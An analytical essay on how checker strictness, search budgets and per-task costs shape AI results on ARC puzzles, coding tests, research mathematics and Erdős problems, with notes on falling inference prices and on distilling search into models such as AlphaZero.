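The rarer right answers are, the stricter a checker needs to be. Suppose GPT-4o writes 8,000 programs for a puzzle and one in 1,000 is right, so eight are right. A checker that accepts every right program and wrongly accepts one in 100 of the others will let through the eight right ones and about 80 wrong ones. If the system picks one of these programs at random, it will be right about 9% of the time.

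In general, if *p* is the chance that a candidate is right and *f* is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one, the share of accepted candidates that are right is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Chance that a candidate is right | Checker accepts 1 wrong candidate in 100 | Checker accepts 1 wrong candidate in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

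The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, because ten times as many samples produce ten times as many right answers that pass the checker and ten times as many wrong ones. So a loose checker that works well on easy problems becomes useless on hard ones, and spending more money on samples doesn't help.

The same point can be expressed in bits. Picking one program out of 8,000 takes about 13 bits, but a checker that accepts one wrong candidate in 100 supplies at most 6.6. The previous section treated the number of attempts as a limit on how much of an answer search can supply. The checker sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies.

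A majority vote among the programs that fit the demonstrations can recover some of the missing information. In the example, the eight right programs all produce the same output grid, while the 80 wrong ones may produce dozens of different grids. Greenblatt's method used this kind of vote. Voting fails when many of the wrong programs make the same mistake.

### Programs that fit the examples by the wrong rule

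ARC's demonstration pairs rule out most wrong programs, but not all of them. For any puzzle, a program can store the three demonstration outputs, print the matching one when given a demonstration input, and print a blank grid for anything else. It passes the check without encoding the rule. Realistic failures are less obvious, because a wrong rule can fit all the examples by coincidence.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied how often this happens. The researchers, part of a group around Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-style tasks, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". They gave the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 one attempt per task, and asked for both the output grid and the rule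 in words. People then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

Given the grids as text and access to Python, o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the tasks, slightly more than the 73% that people achieved in an earlier study. But about 27% of the right grids from o3 and Gemini, and about 19% of those from Claude, came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

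In one task, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that encodes each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another task, the solver had to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the values that occur least often and take the second smallest, which fitted the demonstrations and also gave the right test grid. A search that checks candidates on the demonstrations would accept both rules, and checking against the hidden test grid would rule out only Gemini's.

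The comparison with people has weaknesses. People saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts with numbers. They had no rules from people who got the grid wrong, and they couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. Two raters agreed on a rule's category about 85% of the time. In a repeat test on 48 tasks, only a little over half of the cases that could be compared received the same category in all three runs. The models' stated rules may also differ from how they reached their answers, though the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

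None of these models ran a massive search, so a model can solve a puzzle by a shortcut without drawing many samples. Massive search with a weak checker makes shortcuts harder to notice, because every candidate that passes fits the examples and so looks equally good.

More test inputs would expose many of these shortcuts. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the right grid for 63.48% of all test inputs. It solved at least one input on 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23.17%.

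If the model had either applied a task's rule perfectly or failed completely, all three figures would have been about the same. If it had solved each input independently with a 63% chance, it would have solved all ten on only 1% of the tasks. The actual results fall between these cases. The model often had a partly right rule, or had the right rule but applied it unreliably. An ARC task with a single test input can't distinguish such a model from one that fully understands the rule.

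Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, VARC, directly on the demonstrations. It solved all ten test inputs on 2% of the tasks with three demonstrations per task, and on 58.3% with 24. Extra demonstrations would also help a search, since a rule that fits three examples by coincidence is much less likely to fit 24.

### Software tests

Like demonstration pairs, software tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input they don't cover. A search that generates thousands of candidates is more likely to include such a program.

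Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out, such as zero where it specifies a positive number.

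In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different verdicts on the same program from one run to the next. A system that makes 250 attempts has 250 chances to pass such a test by luck. The effect was small in this case, since Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the faulty problems.

### Votes, judging models and expert readers

When a problem comes with neither examples nor tests, a system has to rely on a majority vote or a judging model. A vote needs no extra model, but it misses right answers that appear only rarely. A judging model could in principle find them by reading the reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked 15 solutions by hand, from school problems that Llama solved in at most one attempt out of ten, and found 11 of them sound. Three of the others came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. The judging model still did no better than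 the vote, so it failed to use evidence that a careful human reader could see.

Human experts are better checkers, but they are slow. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought together 30 experts to grade anonymised solutions to ten problems. Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. The AI systems had 24 hours and no human help, and First Proof deducted points for wrong answers so that submitting nothing was better than guessing.

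OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, software that an academic team had built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Another system, based on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every submission. Similar spending therefore produced very different results depending on the model proposing the solutions. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system, but no system solved all ten.

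The experts could also judge things that a mechanical checker ignores. They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. But 30 mathematicians took two days to grade a few dozen solutions, so they could not feasibly read 1,000 candidates per problem. A system that searches at that scale has to judge the candidates itself or use a checker that takes less expert time.

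### Proof verifiers and the Erdős problems

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel is close to an ideal checker for massive search because it takes little compute to run and almost never accepts a wrong proof.

By 2026, AI systems had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but outsiders found it hard to judge how much search the successes had required. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported early that year on a database of attempts that showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier problems. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that failures rarely get published. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* made a related objection after an OpenAI model disproved a famous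 geometry conjecture. It argued that without evidence that earlier models couldn't do the same, the success "could just be a function of search" across all the open Erdős problems.

A company that tries hundreds of problems and announces only the ones it solves is doing a second kind of search, over problems rather than answers. This may give a misleading impression even if each solution took a single attempt. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI announced ten new results in August and said that finding them took about $2,000 in tokens. That figure doesn't include the cost of any other problems OpenAI may have tried.

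Adamczewski and Bloom removed this uncertainty in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

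GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. One of the two, problem 74, is about colouring the points of a network so that points joined by a line get different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was very nearly two-colourable. Astra's proof shows that three colours are enough when the pieces are close enough to two-colourable.

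Epoch AI, which ran the tests, also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. It had solved five conjectures at least once by the end:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
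| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. The successful attempts in the table add up to about $4,600, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts. Problem 1, open since 1931, concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every subset must have a different sum. Astra had disproved it in the official run too, but that solution cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices and had calculated its costs at about half the true rate, so it later disqualified the solutions that had exceeded the limit.

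The results of the repeated attempts are more informative than the total. On problems 74 and 126, Astra succeeded every time, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that it found three distinct arguments for each. Extra attempts were unnecessary there, and chance is a poor explanation. On problems 548 and 571, a single attempt would probably have failed, so the extra attempts mattered. For 56 of the other conjectures, all 172 attempts failed. That is about three attempts each, and a model with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. More attempts may therefore have solved a few of these conjectures.

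Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is right, but a submission could still redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or declare the result as an axiom. Epoch AI guarded against this with Comparator, a program that requires the statement and all its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. Comparator can't detect whether the trusted copy misstates the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that an AI system translated 18 of the 68 statements into Lean, and that errors may remain even though Bloom reviewed them.

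A model can also fail verification after finding a correct argument, because it may be unable to translate the argument into Lean. When another group translated OpenAI's 18-page disproof of the geometry conjecture into Lean, the translation was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. A model that had to do this within $300 would probably score zero on a problem it had solved.

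Later results suggest that AI systems can do much better than the official score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. Those solutions were produced outside the test, so they don't show what any model can do for $300 per problem.

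### How to divide the credit

Blind search is impractical even with a perfect checker. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 possible texts of 1,000 characters, and a proof of an Erdős problem is much longer. Most of the credit for Astra's proofs therefore belongs to the model, which narrowed the possibilities enough to make the search practical.

Success needs both a proposer and a checker, so there is no single correct way to split the credit between them, but one can be changed while the other is held fixed. *FrontierMath Erdős* varied the proposer. It gave five models the same verifier, the same tools and nominally the same budget, and only Astra solved anything. Two solved problems against none would be weak evidence alone, but Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on problems 74 and 126, so luck is an unlikely explanation. *Large Language Monkeys* kept Llama's samples and changed the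 checker, which raised the score from 41% to 98%.

The second comparison doesn't show that the checker deserves 57 points of credit, because that checker was the answer key. How much credit a system deserves depends on who supplies the checker. The demonstrations in an ARC puzzle and the rules of Lean are part of the problem, so a system that tests its ideas against them is doing what a sensible person would do. The examiner holds the answer key, so a score that depends on it measures whether the model might occasionally produce the right answer, not whether it can pick that answer out. When a model writes its own tests, as o3 did at the programming olympiad, the checking is part of its ability, and it deserves credit for both producing and checking the answer.

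Chollet's 2019 formula makes a similar distinction. It counts the result of a hidden test as experience, but not what a system could work out from rules it already has. Under that definition, a solver that calls Lean 10,000 times hasn't received any help.

In practice, Lean is still a great help, during the search as well as at the end. In the 15 hours Astra spent on problem 74, it could run Lean on a partial proof at any time and correct the errors. Its attempts were therefore unlike independent samples, since each failure could improve the next attempt. Such a success is strong evidence that the model can find and repair an argument when a reliable checker identifies its mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the model would notice those mistakes without help, as it would have to in law, medicine or most of science, where no kernel exists. Astra's seven correct solutions on First Proof are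 better evidence of that ability, because the graders saw its proofs only after it had finished, and a wrong proof would have lost it points.

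## What an expensive run costs, and how fast that cost has fallen

Every dollar figure for o3-preview is an estimate. OpenAI never sold the model, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the prices of other OpenAI models. ARC Prize has used three prices since December 2024, so its estimate for the 1,024-sample run has changed from about $3,400 per task to $34,000 and then to $4,560, all for the same number of tokens. Any estimate of how fast the cost of such a success has fallen depends on which of these prices one starts from.

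### Three prices for the same tokens

The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 semi-private tasks, or 57 million per task. At $80 per million tokens, that comes to $4,560 per task. The smaller run used 335,000 tokens per task, which cost $26.80 at the same price.

The first estimate used about $60 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's o1. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more compute-hungry version of o1 that cost ten times as much per token. In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 that OpenAI charges for o3-pro. Applying each price to the token counts gives these costs per task:

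| Run | Tokens per task | At $60 per million | At $600 per million | At $80 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | 335,000 | $20 | $201 | $27 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | 57 million | $3,420 | $34,200 | $4,560 |
| Public, 6 samples | 278,000 | $17 | $167 | $22 |
| Public, 1,024 samples | 23.8 million | $1,425 | $14,250 | $1,900 |

One row of ARC Prize's current table uses a different token price from the others. It lists the six-sample run on the public tasks at $66,772, or $167 per task. That is about $600 per million tokens, so the row appears to have kept the o1-pro price when the rest of the table moved to $80. At $80, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task. The listed figure makes the larger public run look only 11 times as expensive as the six-sample run, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

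ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop explained the March 2025 change to TechCrunch in an article that BusinessGhana republished. He thought o1-pro's price was closer to o3-preview's true cost because of the amount of test-time compute o3-preview had used, but he called that price a proxy and kept the result labelled as a preview.

Knoop's reasoning may count some of the computation twice. o1-pro could be expensive per token because OpenAI does extra work for each answer, such as running several attempts, and bills the customer for only some of it. The price of the billed tokens would then also cover the unbilled work. But ARC Prize's token counts for o3-preview seem to include every attempt, since the larger run made 171 times as many attempts as the smaller one and used 170 times as many tokens. Multiplying those counts by o1-pro's price would then charge for the extra attempts twice. OpenAI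 hasn't published enough to settle this, and using o3-pro's price could cause the same problem.

ARC Prize had intended to use o3's own price once OpenAI published it. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released o3 was a smaller model than the preview, so its price would probably have understated the preview's cost. No OpenAI product exactly matches what ARC Prize tested, so the $80 figure is best read as the least bad option.

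The price used also affects whether the 75.7% score was eligible for first place. The public leaderboard capped spending at $10,000 per entry. The six-sample run on the semi-private tasks cost about $2,000 at the original price and $2,680 at the current one, but $20,100 at the o1-pro price, about twice the cap. If the cap also covers the public tasks, the entry cost about $11,600 at the current price, which is slightly too much.

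### What a list price leaves out

Even the right price list would show only what a customer would have paid. A company that earns a margin charges more than the computation costs it, and one that subsidises its service to attract customers charges less. If half of o3-pro's price is margin, the larger run cost OpenAI about $2,280 per task. Outsiders don't know the margin, and it can change from one model to the next. Some of the apparent fall in computing costs may therefore come from companies accepting less profit, and some of it could reverse if investors stopped covering losses.

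The cost per task has no separate entry for training either. This is reasonable when estimating the cost of one more puzzle, because the developer has already paid for the training, but it matters more when estimating what it took to solve any puzzles at all. If a model cost $100 million to train, spreading that cost over ten trillion tokens sold to customers adds $10 per million tokens. Spreading it over 100 billion tokens adds $1,000 per million, more than any of the three prices above. A model that OpenAI ran for a few tests and never sold is closer to the second case, although the company presumably used much of what it learned from that model in later products.

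Reported run costs also leave out human work on the surrounding software. Ryan Greenblatt spent six days refining prompts and grid descriptions, which improved his program search a great deal. If his time was worth $1,000 a day, that work adds $60 per task when spread over 100 tasks and less than a cent per task over a million.

Cost per task is an average over tasks that vary widely, and a model may spend the most on the ones it gets wrong. When ARC Prize tested the released o3, the answers returned first were more often right, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high also made the model use more tokens on puzzles it could solve at either setting. A large part of a run's cost can therefore go to failures and unnecessary checking, and a system that could identify early the puzzles it would fail would cost much less for the same score.

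### What a person costs

ARC Prize says that a person could solve ARC tasks for about $5 each, based on having paid people to do so. At current prices, the smaller o3-preview run cost about five times as much as a person and the larger run about 900 times as much. Chollet added that a person uses only a few cents of energy, but that compares the person's energy cost with o3-preview's full retail price. The equivalent figure for o3-preview would be the cost of the electricity its computers used, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

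The $5 figure is uncertain. People take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task, so $5 per task would be $600 an hour. Nobody needs to pay that much for puzzle solving, so most of the money presumably went on recruiting people, bringing them to a session and paying for time between tasks. At $30 an hour, half a minute of work costs 25 cents. ARC Prize's figures for people on ARC-AGI-2 range from $2 to $17 per task, depending on how much of the attendance fee they include.

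The cost of hiring people also depends on the score required. The average participant scored below both o3-preview runs, so an employer who needed 98% would have to find unusually good solvers or pay several people per puzzle. In the New York University study, the combined attempts of ten people per task solved 99% of the tasks. At $5 per attempt, ten people would cost $50 per task, and someone would still have to pick out the right answers.

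Despite these uncertainties, o3-preview cost more than a person in December 2024. Even at the lowest price for o3-preview and the highest for a person, the larger run cost about 200 times as much as a person. The smaller run cost $20 against a person's $17 at those prices, which favour o3-preview most, and several times as much as a person at ARC Prize's current figures for both.

### The price of the same score, a year later

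Measuring how far the price of a score has fallen requires a later system that scores at least as high. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored too low. At its medium setting it got 53% on the semi-private tasks, and it would have reached only 60% even if it had solved the seven unanswered tasks that ARC Prize counted as wrong. The costs that ARC Prize published with that test, $1.22 per task at the low setting and $2.52 at medium, were for ARC-AGI-2.

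Lower scores had already become much cheaper by then. The Decoder reports that o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released at the same time, scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents per task, while o1-pro had needed about $11 for a comparable result. That would be a 220-fold difference, but it is somewhat uncertain because ARC Prize also gave five cents as the cost for o4-mini on ARC-AGI-2, and the two benchmarks may not cost the same.

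In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the smaller o3-preview run. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, lists the model at 75% for $0.493 per task. A preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the larger run at 87.5%, for what the post says was "presumably" $44.26, since the true cost was unknown. A month later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's claim that this cost roughly 390 times less than o3-preview. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* puts o3-preview's cost at roughly $4,500 per task, which implies about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. In early 2026 ARC Prize verified Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% for $0.52.

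The table shows how many times cheaper each system was than o3-preview, for each of the three prices.

| Later system | Score | Cost per task | Compared with | From $60 | From $80 | From $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 6 samples (75.7%) | 41 | 54 | 410 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | $44.26, presumed | 1,024 samples (87.5%) | 77 | 103 | 770 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | about $12 | 1,024 samples | 290 | 390 | 2,900 |
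| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 6 samples | 39 | 52 | 390 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 1,024 samples | 6,600 | 8,800 | 66,000 |

Comparing o3-preview with Gemini 3.1 Pro can show that the cost fell by a factor of either 39 or 66,000 in little more than a year.

The fairest comparison is between the six-sample run and Gemini 3 Pro, because their scores are almost equal and neither developer was paying heavily for the last few points. At ARC Prize's current price, the cost fell about 54-fold in eleven months. Comparing the run with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead gives a 52-fold fall over fourteen months, but this understates the progress because the newer model also solved 22 more tasks in every 100.

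The 8,800-fold fall is correct for the cost of scoring 87.5%, but it is a poor guide to how much cheaper a typical puzzle has become. In December 2024, o3-preview with 1,024 samples was the only system known to reach that score on the semi-private tasks, so anyone who needed it would have paid $4,560 per task. The smaller run scored only about 12 points lower, and over 99% of the larger run's cost went on those extra points. Most of the 8,800-fold fall reflects how inefficient it was to gain them by repetition.

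Even the 54-fold figure may overstate the drop in cost, because o3-preview wasn't necessarily the cheapest way to reach 75% in 2024. A large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set. The 2025 contest winner cost $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. If the 2024 entries cost about the same, an ensemble of 100 would have cost about $20 per task, less than the six-sample run at its current price. But the private and semi-private sets may differ in difficulty, and nobody had entered the ensemble as a single system.

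By the summer of 2026, so many models scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1 that it was no longer much use for tracking prices. ARC Prize's running list of scores, *Results*, shows GPT-5.6 at 97.5% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge calls the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, negligible but gives no dollar figure. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the same 97.5% for Anthropic's model, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored exactly 98.5%.

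The list also shows that small models can now reach the old scores. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters judging by its name, scored 87.5%, the same as o3-preview with 1,024 samples. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from a line of low-cost models, scored 53.5% in July, about the same as the released o3 at medium effort. The list doesn't include costs, so these results can't be added to the table above.

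### Price per solved puzzle

Cost per task counts the money spent on a puzzle whether or not the system solves it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines an alternative, the price per completed task. A simple version divides the cost per task by the share of tasks solved, which spreads the cost of failures over the successes. On ARC-AGI-1 this changes little because the scores are high. The smaller o3-preview run cost about $35 per solved puzzle and the larger one about $5,200.

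On ARC-AGI-2 it matters much more, because early scores were so low:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium (April 2025) | 2.9% | $2.52 | $87 |
| o4-mini, medium (April 2025) | 2.3% | $0.23 | $10 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |

Between the released o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost per task fell 2.6-fold while the cost per solved puzzle fell about 70-fold, so comparing only the cost per task would miss most of the improvement. The score and cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro are from *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

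Cost per solved puzzle is also a flawed measure. The competition winner has the lowest, but spending more on it would not make it as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro, because three runs at $0.20 each would mostly solve the same quarter of the puzzles. This comparison is only approximate, since the winner ran on the private set. A low cost per solved puzzle also helps a customer only if there is a way to tell which answers are right. The released o3 scored 2.9%, so without a checker its answers would have been nearly worthless at any price.

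### Estimates across many benchmarks

ARC is one small family of puzzles. Epoch AI estimated price trends more broadly in a 2025 analysis. For a given level of performance on a benchmark, it found the cheapest model that reached that level at each date and measured how fast the price per token fell. The median decline was 50-fold per year, with rates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

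*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper from the MIT research group FutureTech, gives a lower estimate, finding that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. It measures the price of running the benchmark, not just the price per token, so it also accounts for how many tokens a model uses. This matters because reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, the customer's bill only halves.

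The cost of reaching a given score can also fall while token prices stay the same. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same token price as Gemini 3 Pro. The new model cost about as much per ARC-AGI-1 task but scored 98%, up from 75%, so a 90% score had become far cheaper.

The 54-fold fall in ARC costs over eleven months is equivalent to about 78-fold per year, and the 52-fold fall over fourteen months to about 30-fold per year. Epoch AI's median lies between these two rates, and both are well above the MIT range. The 8,800-fold fall is equivalent to about 2,400-fold per year, which is faster than any rate Epoch AI found.

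The ARC rates are probably high partly because they start from an expensive run. OpenAI was demonstrating an unreleased model, and ARC Prize describes the resources it applied as close to the maximum. The first system to reach a score is often expensive because its developer cares more about the score than the bill, and the price will fall quickly once anybody tries to economise. Prices should fall more slowly when the trend starts from products people were already buying. The MIT range is therefore the safer guide for forecasting the cost of established capabilities, while a capability that has only just appeared may become cheaper much faster.

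### What has become more expensive

The best available score tends to cost more over time, even as any given score gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models, the most capable at each date, rises by a factor of 3 to 18 per year as models get bigger and reason for longer.

The two trends are compatible. Suppose the best model today scores 60% on a benchmark and costs $1,000 to run. At the slower of the MIT rates, a 60% score will cost $200 next year. By then the best model may score 80% and cost $3,000 to run. A business that needs only 60% will pay a fifth as much as it does today, while a laboratory that always uses the best model will pay three times as much.

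Prices at a single date show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines ten benchmarks into an index of general ability. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives the cost of running the whole index in early 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5 scored 50 points for $547, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 for $2,486, about 4.5 times as much. But Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed both for $892. A higher cost went with a higher score only among similarly efficient models.

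Three versions of GPT-5.6 allow a cleaner comparison because the same company released them together. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Sol scored 59 points, Terra scored 55 at about half of Sol's cost per task, and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth. Going from Luna to Terra therefore added four points and multiplied the cost by about 2.5, while going from Terra to Sol added another four and roughly doubled it. These points cost far less than o3-preview's last 12, but the second four still added more to the cost than the first four.

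Artificial Analysis also put Sol one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost. Later that summer, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gave average costs per task of $1.54 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, so Sol cost a little more than half as much. Changes to the index, the prices or the settings could explain the change in relative cost. The relative cost of two models on sale at the same time can shift considerably within weeks, so small differences in cost per task don't mean much.

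Harder tests also cost more to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.52 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $0.96 on ARC-AGI-2, and a full run of GPT-5.6 Sol on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 cost close to $20,000, as The Algorithmic Bridge reports. As old benchmarks become cheap to solve, developers move on to problems that still take models a lot of computation, so spending on a difficult problem need not fall.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the costs of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are rising too. He had questioned the economics of expensive models in 2025, pointing out that o3-preview needed 1,024 attempts per task to reach its best score, BusinessGhana reports. Whether rising agent costs are a problem depends on what the agents do for the money, since longer jobs also cost more when people do them. Suppose an agent used to do jobs that take a person one hour for $10 each. If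 it now does eight-hour jobs for $80, it still costs $10 for each hour a person would have worked. If the eight-hour job costs $400, the hourly cost has risen to $50, and if that cost kept rising with the length of the job, hiring a person would eventually be cheaper.

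## Why costs fall, and what a cheap run shows about an earlier expensive one

Defenders of expensive successes often argue that whatever costs thousands of dollars today will cost cents in a few years, so the price of the first success is no reason to give it less weight. This argument assumes that the price of a new capability soon falls, that the later cheap system has the same ability as the expensive one, and that the fall in price is evidence about the expensive system.

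There is good evidence that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls over time. On the fairest comparison, the cost of matching o3-preview's 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell about fifty-fold in a year. Whether the cheaper system has the same ability as the earlier one depends on what made it cheaper.

### Cheaper runs of the same model

If OpenAI ran o3-preview on chips that did twice as much work per dollar, the price would halve, but the system's tokens, answers and ability would stay the same. A lower profit margin would also cut the price without changing the system's ability.

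Better hardware and software for running models probably explain only a small part of the recent falls in cost. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which is a large gain for an industry but far short of fifty-fold.

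A model can also become cheaper to run if its search wastes less computation. Extra computation can go toward revising one answer several times or writing many separate answers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that easy questions benefit from revision alone, while hard ones often do best with a mixture of the two. Choosing the mixture to suit the question's difficulty and the computation budget gave better results than writing many answers and keeping the best, with up to four times less computation. The model's knowledge stays the same, but the whole system improves because it uses computation more efficiently.

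### How search becomes learned skill

A developer can also train a model on the results of earlier search so that it needs less search later. The clearest example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017). AlphaZero started with random play and no knowledge of chess except the rules.

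AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's likely result. These guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores moves it has rarely tried. Each move's share of the search visits gives a new set of probabilities, which is usually better than the network's own.

AlphaZero plays both sides of a game using these improved probabilities, and then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

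(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty for large parameters

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the result the network predicted. For each move a, π(a) is the probability from the search and p(a) is the probability from the network. The first term trains the network to predict the result from a position, and the second trains it to match the search's move probabilities.

Suppose the network gives a quiet bishop move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move wins the queen six turns later and raises the probability to 70%. Training then moves the network's own estimate towards 70%. In similar positions, the network now rates such a move highly before any search, so the search can look further ahead. Each round of search therefore builds on what the network learned from earlier rounds.

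AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and didn't lose a game in a 100-game match against it. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. But those four hours used 5,000 specialised processors to generate practice games, which means much of the computation had moved from the match to the training.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord calls the two halves of this cycle amplification and distillation. Search amplifies a model into a stronger but more expensive player, and training distils that player's choices into a new model. Ord notes that the new model won't be quite as good as the old model with search, but will be better than the old model alone.

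### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much chess skill remains when search is switched off. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's judgement of each possible move, and ran a tournament between chess programs with and without search. The ratings are on the Elo scale, on which a player should score about 91% against an opponent rated 400 points lower.

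| System | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor | 2292 | 2858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's judgements | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish itself) |

In the first two rows, the program without search plays the move its network rates highest. Leela with search should score about 96% against Leela without it, so the network has learned much of what the search finds, but not all. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach.

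Their own network nevertheless reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that the network has never seen. Its training data consisted of 15.3 billion judgements, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

The largest network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) plays without search. It reached a slightly higher rating than the network above with about 30 times less computation per move, mainly because its design is better suited to the chessboard. Monroe and Chalmers trained it on 500 million games in which an earlier network had examined about 600 positions before each move. At roughly 200 positions per game, that makes about 60 trillion examined positions. The new network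 needs only one evaluation per move because the earlier network did that search while producing the training games.

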